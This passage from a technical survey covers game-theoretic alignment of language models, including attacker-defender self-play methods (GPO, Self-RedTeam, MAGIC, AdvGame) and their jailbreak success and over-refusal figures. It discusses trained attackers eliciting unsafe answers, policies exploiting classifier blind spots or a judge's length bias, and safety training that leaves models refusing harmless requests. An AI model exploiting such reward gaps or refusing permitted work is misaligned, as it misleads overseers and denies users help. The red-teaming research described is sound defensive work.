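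For a finite list of responses, the average policy provably comes within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best worst-case payoff, plus an error of $\rho\gamma_{\min}$, where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest allowed value of $\gamma$. The proof requires $\gamma_{\min} \geq 1/(4\tau)$, so this error is at least $\rho/(4\tau)$ and grows without limit as $\tau$ goes to zero. The worst-case number of rounds also grows exponentially in $1/\tau$. A stronger assumption removes the extra error but not the exponential growth in rounds.

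Ahmed and colleagues used τ = 0.05 and ρ between 0.1 and 0.4 in their small-game experiments. At ρ = 0.2, the error term is at least 1, while win rates only range from 0 to 1. They say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

The method still worked well on those games. Each had three responses in a cycle, with one very narrow margin and two wide ones. At ρ = 0.2, the baseline, an equilibrium policy for the estimated preferences, fell 0.032 short of the best worst-case value. Robust training reduced the shortfall to 0.0014. But robust policies can do worse than the baseline when the estimate is better than expected. Those trained for ρ = 0.4 did so in every game when the preferences could differ from the estimate by only 0.05.

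Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a summarisation task, using PairRM as the estimated preference model. PairRM is not a Bradley-Terry model, but only 1.4% of the answer triples they checked formed cycles. Three other language models compared the robust policy's summaries with those from Nash-MD. The robust policy won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of the six tests, and 49.2% in the other. Since the judges were not used in training, the result suggests that the policy still performs well when preferences change somewhat. But the robust method also trained its own opponent instead of using Nash-MD's mixture, so the adversarial preference model may not explain the whole gain.

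### Solving the game over sampled answers

The game can also be solved after training, separately for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, which draws $N$ answers from an existing model and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It solves the resulting $N \times N$ game by linear programming and draws the final answer from the equilibrium. Because there is no network to train, the policy can represent the solution exactly. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the game has no KL penalty and therefore no τ.

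Let $\epsilon_P$ be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the base model μ. The coverage coefficient here is

$$C = \max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right] = \frac{1}{\min_y \mu(y)}$$

The second equality holds because the worst policy always gives the rarest answer. Hosseini and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Gap} \leq 3\,\epsilon_P\,C \qquad\text{when}\qquad N \geq 4\,C\log\frac{2}{\epsilon_P}$$

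In the running example with a uniform base model, $C$ is 3, so an error of 0.01 gives a gap of at most 0.09 with 64 samples. For text, $C$ is enormous. If every 100-token answer were equally likely, the theorem would require more than $10^{470}$ samples. The bound also gives no guarantee unless $\epsilon_P$ is below a third of the rarest answer's probability. Hosseini and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so a better proof can't remove this dependence. A preference model can be badly wrong about one very rare answer without much effect on its average error, and that answer may be the strongest rival.

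The method does much better against the base model's own answers. Suppose the preference model is exact, equilibria are unique, and we sample one more answer from the base model. The new answer can beat the equilibrium over the first $N$ answers only if it belongs to the equilibrium over all $N+1$. Each of the $N+1$ answers is equally likely to be the new one, so if $N$ is 63 and equilibria typically mix three answers, the new answer beats the mixture at most 3/64 of the time, or less than 5%.

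The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic updates on the sampled answers and returns the average policy. Its guarantee is nearly the same, with 5 in place of 3. Keeping the average is easy here because the policy is just a list of $N$ probabilities.

Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods on the preference datasets TL;DR, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. Both improved substantially on the base model, and on TL;DR they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. Nash Mirror Descent's results changed little with its regularisation setting. The methods need less computation for training but more for each answer, since comparing 64 samples in pairs takes 2,016 calls to the preference model.

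## What changes when the two players have different jobs?

In the preference game, both players answer the same prompt, so one policy can play both roles. Other alignment games lack this symmetry. For example, one model may write difficult prompts for another to answer, or a policy may play against weights that enforce safety constraints. Developers then have to train two different strategies.

Von Neumann's theorem doesn't require symmetry, so an equilibrium still exists when there are finitely many prompts and answers. But symmetry no longer guarantees that the game's value is zero, and the value isn't known in advance, which makes progress harder to measure. In the preference game, a policy isn't at equilibrium if any rival beats it more than half the time. Here, a defender whose payoff an attacker holds down to 0.3 may still be at equilibrium, because 0.3 may be the most that any defender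 can guarantee.

### One model writes the prompts

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, train an attacker to find prompts that the defender answers badly. Their reason is that a fixed set of training prompts may miss the model's weaknesses. Write ν for the attacker's distribution over prompts. In their method, Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO), the defender maximises and the attacker minimises

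$$J(\pi,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - D(x)\Big]$$

The diversity score $D(x)$ is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the defender's update, as the opponent's term does in a separable payoff. It affects only what the attacker writes. Zheng and colleagues show that without such a term, the attacker would settle on a single prompt.

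The reward $r(x,y)$ is not separable, but the defender sees the prompt before it answers, which simplifies its problem. In each round it maximises its reward minus $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)$, averaged over the attacker's prompts. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

With exact updates, the defender's last policy converges on every prompt the attacker sometimes sends, no matter how often, because sending a prompt more often increases the reward and the KL penalty on that prompt equally. The attacker's distribution still matters in practice, because training covers few prompts and one network answers them all.

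GPO's theorem covers the average policies of both players. It assumes exact updates from a uniform start and proves a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. With $N_x$ prompts, $N_y$ answers and payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi,\bar\nu) \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\log N_x}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N_y}{T}}$$

For prompts and answers of 100 tokens each, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 87 million rounds. Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the practical one returns the last policies. Its payoff also changes during training because $D$ compares each prompt with all earlier ones, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed payoff.

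Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

| Training | Anthropic red-teaming prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| RLHF | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| GPO without diversity | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
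| GPO with diversity | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

Most of the improvement over RLHF came from the diversity term. However, the reward measured only safety, so a model could maximise it by refusing everything. Zheng and colleagues leave helpfulness to future work.

### A safety guarantee from refusal

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In the idealised game, an unsafe response earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and a safe and helpful answer can earn up to 1. Their theorem states that a defender at equilibrium in this game responds safely to every prompt.

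The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would hold the defender's payoff to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1 too. But the defender could get 0 by refusing every prompt, so this can't be an equilibrium.

Refusal puts a floor under the unknown value of the game. The same argument also covers policies that are only near equilibrium. Always refusing earns at least 0 against any attacker, so for every pair of policies

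$$\min_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;\geq\; -\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\nu)$$

A gap of 0.01 means that no prompt has an expected payoff below −0.01. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one.

The guarantee also concerns expected payoffs, so a defender that answers at random can still be unsafe some of the time. Suppose there are two prompts. The only safe response to the first is to refuse, which earns 0. On the second, a helpful answer earns 0.5 and an unsafe one earns −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender always refuses it. If the defender received the second prompt, it would give the helpful answer two thirds of the time and the unsafe one a third of the time, for an average payoff of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by switching prompts and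 the defender gains nothing by improving its answer to a prompt it never receives. Yet a user who sends the second prompt gets an unsafe answer a third of the time.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules out such cases by treating the game as sequential. It uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If each prompt has a safe fallback worth at least 0, a best response uses only answers worth at least 0, so every response is safe, rather than responses being safe only on average. In the example, the defender would always give the helpful answer to the second prompt.

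This stronger result doesn't depend on the attacker, because any policy that is optimal on every prompt has the same property, with or without a game. Such a policy is hard to reach, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. They take turns training each model while the other is frozen, which improves the defender only on prompts the attacker writes.

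### What the trained game leaves out

Liu and colleagues train on a different payoff from the one in their theorem. The defender gains or loses an amount $h$ depending on whether its response is harmless, and an amount $f$ depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. Refusing a harmless prompt therefore earns $h-f$, while giving a harmful answer to it earns $f-h$. If the two weights are equal, both earn 0, so a payoff of at least 0 no longer implies safety. The argument works if $h$ is larger than $f$, because refusal then always earns more than 0 and every unsafe response earns less than 0.

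Both players also receive a reward for following a format, and the attacker receives another for preserving the intent of the original prompt. These rewards don't cancel between the players, so the full game isn't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as soft constraints on which policies each player may use, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged.

The proof doesn't quite hold under the example constraints, which require the defender not to refuse harmless requests and the attacker to remain capable of writing harmless prompts. It relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same prompt, and the constraints exclude both. Applying the argument to harmful and harmless prompts separately would probably repair the proof, as long as every harmless prompt has a safe answer.

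The reliance on a reward model is harder to repair. A response counts as safe if a classifier labels it safe. If the classifier misses some kind of harmful answer, an equilibrium defender may give such answers without penalty. The attacker isn't rewarded for exposing the problem, because the same classifier decides whether an attack succeeded. Liu and colleagues trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and still found improvements when their usual one, WildGuard, judged the results, which is evidence that the gains aren't specific to one classifier.

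Self-RedTeam also uses one network for both roles, even though the theorem assumes that each player can change its policy independently. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing goals pull the shared weights in conflicting directions, and train two separate models instead.

### Why AdvGame isn't zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues also use separate models in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026). They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, also drops the zero-sum payoff.

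In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can succeed just by making the defender produce gibberish. Paulus and colleagues expect that training on such a game would not reach the equilibrium and would leave the defender fragile. In AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender treat a prompt as the wrong type. It succeeds if the defender complies with a rewritten harmful request, or deflects a rewritten harmless one by offering safe, related information instead of an answer. Gibberish helps neither player, so their payoffs don't sum to zero.

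The minimax theorem and the bound from refusal no longer apply to this game. But Paulus and colleagues argue that it has a unique equilibrium if each player's objective includes a KL penalty and each policy is a table of probabilities. As in GPO, the best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so one can solve for the defender first and then for the attacker's best response.

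This reasoning also assumes that the defender can tell from the rewritten prompt whether the original request was harmful. The payoff depends on the original request, but the defender sees only the rewrite. If an attacker can turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same words, the best answer depends on which is more common, and therefore on the attacker's policy. AdvGame makes such overlaps rarer by penalising rewrites that change the original meaning, but some requests are ambiguous even when the attacker rewrites them faithfully.

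### Safety and helpfulness in the experiments

All three research teams tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. The two later teams also tested the released Self-RedTeam model. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

| Tested by | Model | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
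|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 86.4% | 99.2% | 33.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 97.9% | 34.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% | 34.3% |
| | MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 69.6% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 28.6% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 27.6% |

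The original model's scores differ because each team used a different judge, so only comparisons within a team are reliable. The choice of judge and test settings can also affect whether a method appears to work. On another set of attacks, DAN, Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate from 39.0% to 22.2%. Wen and colleagues measured a drop from 32.7% to only 32.3%, and Paulus and colleagues measured no change from 36.3%.

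Other models lost more helpfulness when trained for safety. MAGIC reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.1% to 31.0%. AdvGame cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 58.6% to 6.4%, but that model then answered only 69.9% of the harmless requests, down from 98.8%. Self-RedTeam lowered Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.7% to 21.4% in the original paper's test. When Paulus and colleagues retrained the model with Self-RedTeam's public code, the score fell from 29.9% to 13.1%.

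The ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, give mixed evidence about whether the game itself helps. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu and colleagues found that 37.2% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after self-play, compared with 50.5% after training on fixed prompts. Both versions included extra supervised training on the original model's answers, and this training, rather than the game, kept the model helpful. Without it, self-play reduced the attack success rate to 27.2%, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from the original 36.9% to 21.0%.

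For MAGIC, the benefit was in helpfulness rather than safety. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with no attacker let 12.7% of attacks succeed, fewer than the full method's 19.8%, but the model answered only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Training with a frozen attacker also let 12.7% succeed, and the model answered 91.6% of the harmless requests, but it scored only 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

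In AdvGame, training the attacker instead of keeping it fixed lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 16.6% to 8.5%. Two other choices had larger effects. The success rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing pairs, and to 49.5% when the training data came from the current models instead of moving averages of their weights. Attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against the AdvGame version most similar to Self-RedTeam, which uses numerical scores. That version differs from Self-RedTeam in its payoff and also in using separate models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much giving up the zero-sum assumption helped.

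Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model under test, come closer to testing a guarantee about every prompt, and neither AdvGame nor MAGIC is close to meeting that guarantee. Against two methods that write readable prompts, AdvGame reduced the success rate on Qwen from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. A method that uses the model's weights to find unreadable text still succeeded 25.3% of the time, although AdvGame isn't designed to stop such attacks. Wen and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. With ten attempts per request, at least one attempt succeeded against MAGIC for 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9% for the original model.

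### A policy against weights on constraints

Safety can also enter as a constraint. Suppose developers want the highest reward among policies whose average score on each safety measure $s_i$ is at least $b_i$. The Lagrangian turns this into a zero-sum game between the policy and a set of weights $\lambda_i \geq 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) + \sum_i \lambda_i\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[s_i(x,y)\big] - b_i\Big)$$

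One player chooses the policy to maximise $L$, and the other chooses the weights to minimise it. When a policy violates a constraint, the bracket is negative, so raising that constraint's weight lowers $L$. When a policy more than satisfies a constraint, its weight falls towards zero. If some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the equilibrium policy is the best one the constraints allow. The constraints apply to averages over prompts, so a policy, unlike a subgame perfect defender, can meet them and still be unsafe on a particular prompt.

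The Lagrangian is additive across objectives, so for fixed weights, optimising the policy is an ordinary RLHF problem with the reward $r + \sum_i \lambda_i s_i$. But the payoff isn't separable between the players, because each weight multiplies a score that depends on the policy. The payoff is also linear in the weights, so the KL penalty stabilises only the policy's side of the game. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the weights in turn or together, may therefore fail to converge in the last iterate, even when the equilibrium is unique.

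For example, suppose a helpful answer has reward 1 and safety score 0, a cautious one has reward 0 and safety score 1, and the average safety score must be at least 0.5. With a uniform reference model, at equilibrium the policy gives each answer half the time and λ = 1. If τ = 0.1 and both players update at the same time with step size η, the updates converge near the equilibrium only if η is below 4τ, or 0.4. With η = 1, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 7% per update.

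Li, Ju and Shroff propose a method that makes both updates optimistic, so that each player responds to a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the last iterate converges to the optimal policy and weights when the policy can be any distribution over responses. In the example, with the prediction that ONPO uses, the distance shrinks by about 31% per update at the same step size.

A network can't represent every distribution, so solving the game may not solve the original problem. As an extreme case, suppose the policy in the example must always give the same answer, and ignore the KL penalty. Only the cautious answer satisfies the constraint, so the best allowed reward is 0. But at every weight λ, at least one answer gives the policy a payoff of 0.5 or more. The minimum is at λ = 1, where both answers give 0.5, so maximising the Lagrangian can still select the answer that violates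 the constraint.

Large networks are much more flexible, but the problem doesn't disappear entirely. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that iterative primal-dual methods often fail to converge, and that methods which choose the weights only once don't find the best policy a language model's parameters can represent.

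## What have experiments on language models found?

In the earliest of these experiments, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text, all starting from the same supervised fine-tuned model. One baseline used ordinary RLHF. The other models used a learned preference model, and each trained against a different mixture of the current policy and the starting model. The mixtures ranged from plain self-play, with no weight on the starting model, through Nash-MD, with intermediate weights, to a fixed opponent, with all the weight on the starting model. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged the summaries.

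| Weight on the starting model | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against RLHF | 48.9% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 56.1% | 50.1% | 43.6% | 28.4% | 14.8% |

Zeng and colleagues still quote the figure of 59.8% in their 2026 tutorial, but it is the best of six Nash-MD settings. The results also jump up and down between neighbouring weights, so an error of several points seems likely. Munos and colleagues used the same training settings for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one, and they say they aimed to illustrate the approach rather than to show that it beats RLHF. They also point out that RLHF used a reward model while the other methods used a preference model, so a difference in quality between the two could explain part of the result.

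### Results on chat models

Later experiments use the same basic procedure. In each round, the current model writes five or eight answers to each prompt. A preference or reward model picks the best and the worst, and the language model trains on that pair. The usual baseline is iterative DPO, which follows the same steps but uses the DPO loss.

The most widely reported benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Judges tend to favour long answers, so researchers usually report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for this bias. The first five rows of the table use this rate.

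| Study and base model | Source of preferences | Before | DPO | IPO | SPPO | INPO | ONPO | COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | 17.1% | 26.4% | 20.1% | 28.5% | | | |
| *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 16.0% | 28.3% | 35.4% | | 37.6% | | |
| Same study and base model | Preference model | 16.0% | 28.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% | 42.6% | | |
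| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Same preference model | | 28.3% | | 38.5% | 44.2% | 48.6% | |
| Same study, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Same preference model | | 32.0% | | 33.1% | 35.3% | 42.8% | |
| *COMAL*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Two reward models | 25.0% | 48.6%† | 50.6% | | 51.6% | | 53.5% |
| Same study, Qwen2.5-7B | Two reward models | 14.7% | 34.8%† | 42.9% | | 39.8% | | 42.2% |

DPO and IPO here mean the iterative versions, except where † marks a single round of DPO. INPO without its KL penalty has the same loss as iterative IPO, so the scores for that version of INPO are in the IPO column.

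Scores are comparable only within a row, even for the third and fourth rows, which use the same base model, preference model and benchmark and come from papers that share a lead author. INPO and DPO score about the same in both rows, but SPPO scores 32.8% in one and 38.5% in the other. This 5.7-point difference is larger than ONPO's 4.4-point lead over INPO.

The runs in the SPPO and INPO papers lasted three rounds. The COMAL run lasted 18 and took about 100 hours on eight GPUs. On Llama, INPO and iterative IPO got rapidly worse after the sixth round, so the table shows their models from that round.

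*COMAL*'s main result is that its method won most direct comparisons with models trained by other methods. On Llama, it won 60.2% of comparisons with iterative IPO, 64.2% with INPO and about 78% with single-round DPO and IPO. On Qwen, it won 56.9% against iterative IPO and 57.9% against INPO. The choice of the 805 test prompts gives a standard error of less than two points, which is too small to explain these leads. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another method that keeps moving its reference policy, and *COMAL* cites the experiments on both methods as evidence that moving the reference policy works for language models.

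All the models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters. These experiments don't show whether the methods work as well on much larger models, or whether any frontier developer uses them.

### How much of the gain comes from solving a game?

The most informative comparison is in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), which trains the same base model with feedback from either a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose preferences can't form cycles, or a preference model, whose preferences can. On AlpacaEval 2, INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points with the reward model and 14.1 with the preference model. On Arena-Hard, it led by 10.5 points with the reward model and 8.2 with the preference model. Most of INPO's advantage therefore doesn't come from handling cyclic preferences.

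Both methods did better on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with the preference model than with the reward model. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* takes this as evidence for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it also cites earlier findings that preference models are more accurate on RewardBench. The better results may therefore come from greater accuracy, which a model could gain by processing both answers together even if people's preferences were perfectly transitive.

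The KL penalty explains little of INPO's lead. Removing it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.2 points with the reward model and by 1.0 with the preference model. Even without the penalty, INPO beat iterative DPO by 7.1 and 13.1 points, respectively. The rest of the lead comes from the difference between the IPO and DPO losses, together with any difference in tuning. But Wu and colleagues found that iterative DPO did better than iterative IPO on Mistral, with their versions finishing at 22.3% and 20.1%. The two studies used different base models and feedback, so it isn't clear which loss is better in general.

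In *COMAL*'s Llama runs, fresh samples mattered more than the choice of solver. Ordinary IPO trained once on answers from the starting model. Iterative IPO went through roughly the same prompts in six batches, generating new answers and updating its reference model for each batch. It won 79% of comparisons with ordinary IPO. COMAL won 60% of comparisons with iterative IPO, a much smaller improvement. Iterative IPO is itself a form of self-play, so its gain over ordinary IPO is evidence for repeated self-play, but not for the extra steps that make the last iterate converge.

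COMAL also had a more flexible training schedule on Llama, with η = 500 for the first six rounds and η = 10 for the other twelve, whereas INPO and iterative IPO had to use one value throughout. Running INPO with COMAL's schedule but a fixed reference model would have shown how much updating the reference model contributes. The Qwen runs are a cleaner test because every method kept η = 500, and COMAL's lead was smaller there.

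The accuracy of the estimated win rates seems to matter little for SPPO. Wu and colleagues still chose the best and worst of five answers, but estimated their win rates only from the comparison between the two. After three rounds, the length-controlled score was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% with the usual estimates. The theoretical update depends on an answer's win rate against the whole policy, so this suggests that choosing good training pairs matters more than computing the target exactly.

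ONPO's gain has another possible explanation, which is that each round trains two models instead of one. Write $w_t(y)$ for the win rate $P(y \succ \pi_t)$. After three rounds of exact updates, multiplicative weights and ONPO give

$$\pi_4 \propto \pi_1\exp\!\big(\eta(w_1+w_2+w_3)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_4 \propto \pi_1\exp\!\big(\eta(w_1+w_2+2w_3)\big)$$

The doubled last term is the forecast that makes the method optimistic, but with so few rounds, it also increases total training by a third. Zhang and colleagues found that ONPO beat the baselines' reported scores on Mistral for values of η from 67 to 200, so its lead doesn't depend on a single value of η. To separate the effect of forecasting from that of extra training, they would also need to give INPO an additional step.

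Tuning can have a larger effect than any of these differences. In *COMAL*'s Llama runs, INPO trained for six rounds with η = 500 won 87% of comparisons with INPO trained for 18 rounds with η = 10. Baselines also vary. The 26.4% for DPO in the table's first row comes from a model that Snorkel AI released. Wu and colleagues' own DPO model, trained with the same base model and preference model, finished at 22.3%. That 4.1-point gap is larger than SPPO's 2.1-point lead over the Snorkel model.

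### The judge and the length of answers

Which method wins can depend on the judge. Iterative IPO beat SPPO when PairRM, which had supplied the training preferences, judged the final models, but SPPO led by more than 8 points when GPT-4 Turbo judged them on AlpacaEval 2. Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. The average answer grew from 1,676 characters to 2,760 with IPO, but only to 2,163 with SPPO.

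Length also affects SPPO's comparison with the Snorkel model, whose answers averaged 2,736 characters. Without length control, SPPO scored 31.0% and the Snorkel model 30.2%, so more than half of SPPO's 2.1-point lead with length control came from the adjustment. The length-controlled comparison may well be fairer, but the size of the lead then depends on how well the adjustment works.

*COMAL*'s direct comparisons use the same two reward models for training and judging. This is the right way to test whether an algorithm solves the game it was given, but it doesn't show that the results would hold with other judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, COMAL beat iterative IPO by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval with Llama but trailed by 0.7 with Qwen. On Arena-Hard it trailed by 2.5 points with Llama and 1.5 with Qwen. *COMAL* points out that these benchmarks compare each model with one fixed opponent, whereas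 an equilibrium policy is supposed to hold up against any opponent. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means the usual benchmarks can't confirm the method's main advantage.

AlpacaEval 2 scores can also exaggerate how capable a model is. The 8-billion-parameter INPO model scored 42.6% on it, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 40.5%, but on the harder requests in Arena-Hard, INPO scored 37.8% and Claude 3 Opus 60.4%. Zhang and colleagues defend AlpacaEval 2 by citing a correlation of 0.98 between its length-controlled scores and people's rankings on Chatbot Arena. However, a high correlation across many chat models doesn't guarantee that the benchmark correctly ranks models trained on preferences similar to the judge's.

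Score differences are much smaller on tests with fixed correct answers, which don't rely on a judge. Across five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction following, INPO averaged 60.0%, SPPO 59.5%, iterative DPO 58.8% and the starting model 55.5%. In the ONPO experiments with Mistral, ONPO averaged 55.4% on a similar set, compared with 54.6% for the starting model. These tests mostly measure what a model learned before alignment, so they are better at detecting damage than improvement. On grade-school mathematics, for instance, Llama scored 77.0% before training, 77.5% after COMAL and 71.5% after iterative IPO.

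### Beating known rivals

Tests against a few rivals give only a lower bound on a policy's duality gap. COMAL's 64.2% win rate against INPO shows that the INPO policy had a gap of at least 0.28. The tests give no positive lower bound for COMAL, because none of the listed rivals beat it.

In the summarisation experiments, win rates against a weak model were a poor guide to performance against a stronger one. With PaLM 2 as the judge, all the trained models beat the starting model 94% to 99% of the time, but their win rates against the RLHF model ranged from 15% to 60%.

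A natural next step is to train a rival specifically to beat the finished policy. Munos and colleagues trained a model this way against their starting model, and it won 94.3% of comparisons. Every other trained model beat the starting model more often, and the RLHF model won 99.0%, so failing to train a strong rival doesn't prove that none exists. The specially trained rival may have learned to exploit its preference model in ways that didn't help when PaLM 2 judged the comparisons.

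Another test of whether a policy has reached equilibrium needs no further training. Every answer an equilibrium policy gives ties with the policy itself, so sampling many answers and keeping the one the preference model ranks highest should bring no advantage under that preference model. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they used PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers from the final SPPO model. The length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 32.1%. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo rather than PairRM, so this result doesn't directly measure the distance from equilibrium. But if PairRM had rated all the answers equally, its choices would have been arbitrary and probably wouldn't have helped. The SPPO model was therefore probably still some way from equilibrium after three rounds.

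### Are the preferences cyclic enough to matter?

The special algorithms for reaching a mixed equilibrium are useful only if preferences contain cycles. In several of these experiments they can't. The reward-model runs of INPO are one example. *COMAL*'s language model runs are another, although this is less obvious, because the training preferences average two Bradley-Terry models to imitate a diverse population. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences between the rewards that the two models give to answers $a$ and $b$. Then

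$$P(a \succ b) = \tfrac12\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\sigma(d_2)$$

This is above one half exactly when $\sigma(d_1) > 1-\sigma(d_2)$. Since $1-\sigma(d_2) = \sigma(-d_2)$, this is equivalent to $d_1 + d_2 > 0$. The answer with the higher total reward is therefore always preferred, and a ranking by total reward has no cycles.

*COMAL* is right that such a mixture doesn't generally fit a single Bradley-Terry model. But for each prompt, always giving the answer with the highest total reward is an equilibrium. Preference cycles also can't explain why INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated after six rounds on Llama. *COMAL* suggests this happened because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been trained extensively and was easy to damage. COMAL's stability in these runs is useful, but only the small matrix games test its ability to handle cycles.

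The preferences in runs with pairwise preference models could contain cycles, but INPO's method of choosing training pairs removes some of these cycles. It compares eight answers in a knockout tournament, matching winners with winners to find the best answer and losers with losers to find the worst. It then compares these two and discards the prompt if the worst answer wins.

Suppose the worst answer beats the best in the final comparison. The worst answer lost its first match to some other answer, $v$. The best answer either beat $v$ or beat an answer that had beaten $v$. (If $v$ were the best answer itself, it would already have beaten the worst one.) These wins form a chain from the best answer through $v$ to the worst, and the final comparison closes the chain into a cycle. Apart from ties, every prompt that this rule discards therefore has a preference cycle among its answers. Zhang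 and colleagues use the same tournament procedure for ONPO. The rule keeps the most visible cycles out of training, but others can remain in the data, including cycles between answers from different rounds.

Measured preference cycles are rare. PairRM's preferences formed a cycle in only 1.4% of the answer triples that Ahmed and colleagues checked on a summarisation task. If a coin flip decided each comparison, the rate would be 25%. Five answers contain ten triples, so at PairRM's measured rate, at most 14% of prompts would have a cycle among five sampled answers. Many of those cycles would involve only mediocre answers, which don't affect the equilibrium. The rate could be higher on open-ended prompts, where people disagree more about what makes a good answer. It could also rise during training, as a model's answers become more alike and comparisons get closer.

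Munos and colleagues' comparisons between whole models also show little sign of cycles. The Nash-MD model with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 of the others, so a game in which players choose among these 14 models has an equilibrium in which both players always choose it. Three of the other models do form a cycle. RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a model with averaged weights 51.2% of the time, and that model beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise. However, these win rates are averaged over prompts, which can hide cycles that run in different directions on different prompts.

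## What can an equilibrium model not deliver?

If training solved the preference game exactly, with no bias from a KL penalty and no estimation error in the preference model, the policy would win at least half the time against any other policy. Cai and colleagues call this standard non-domination and contrast it with maximising an unobserved utility. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers other standards one might want a model to meet, and an equilibrium policy meets some of them but provably fails others.

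### Three standards

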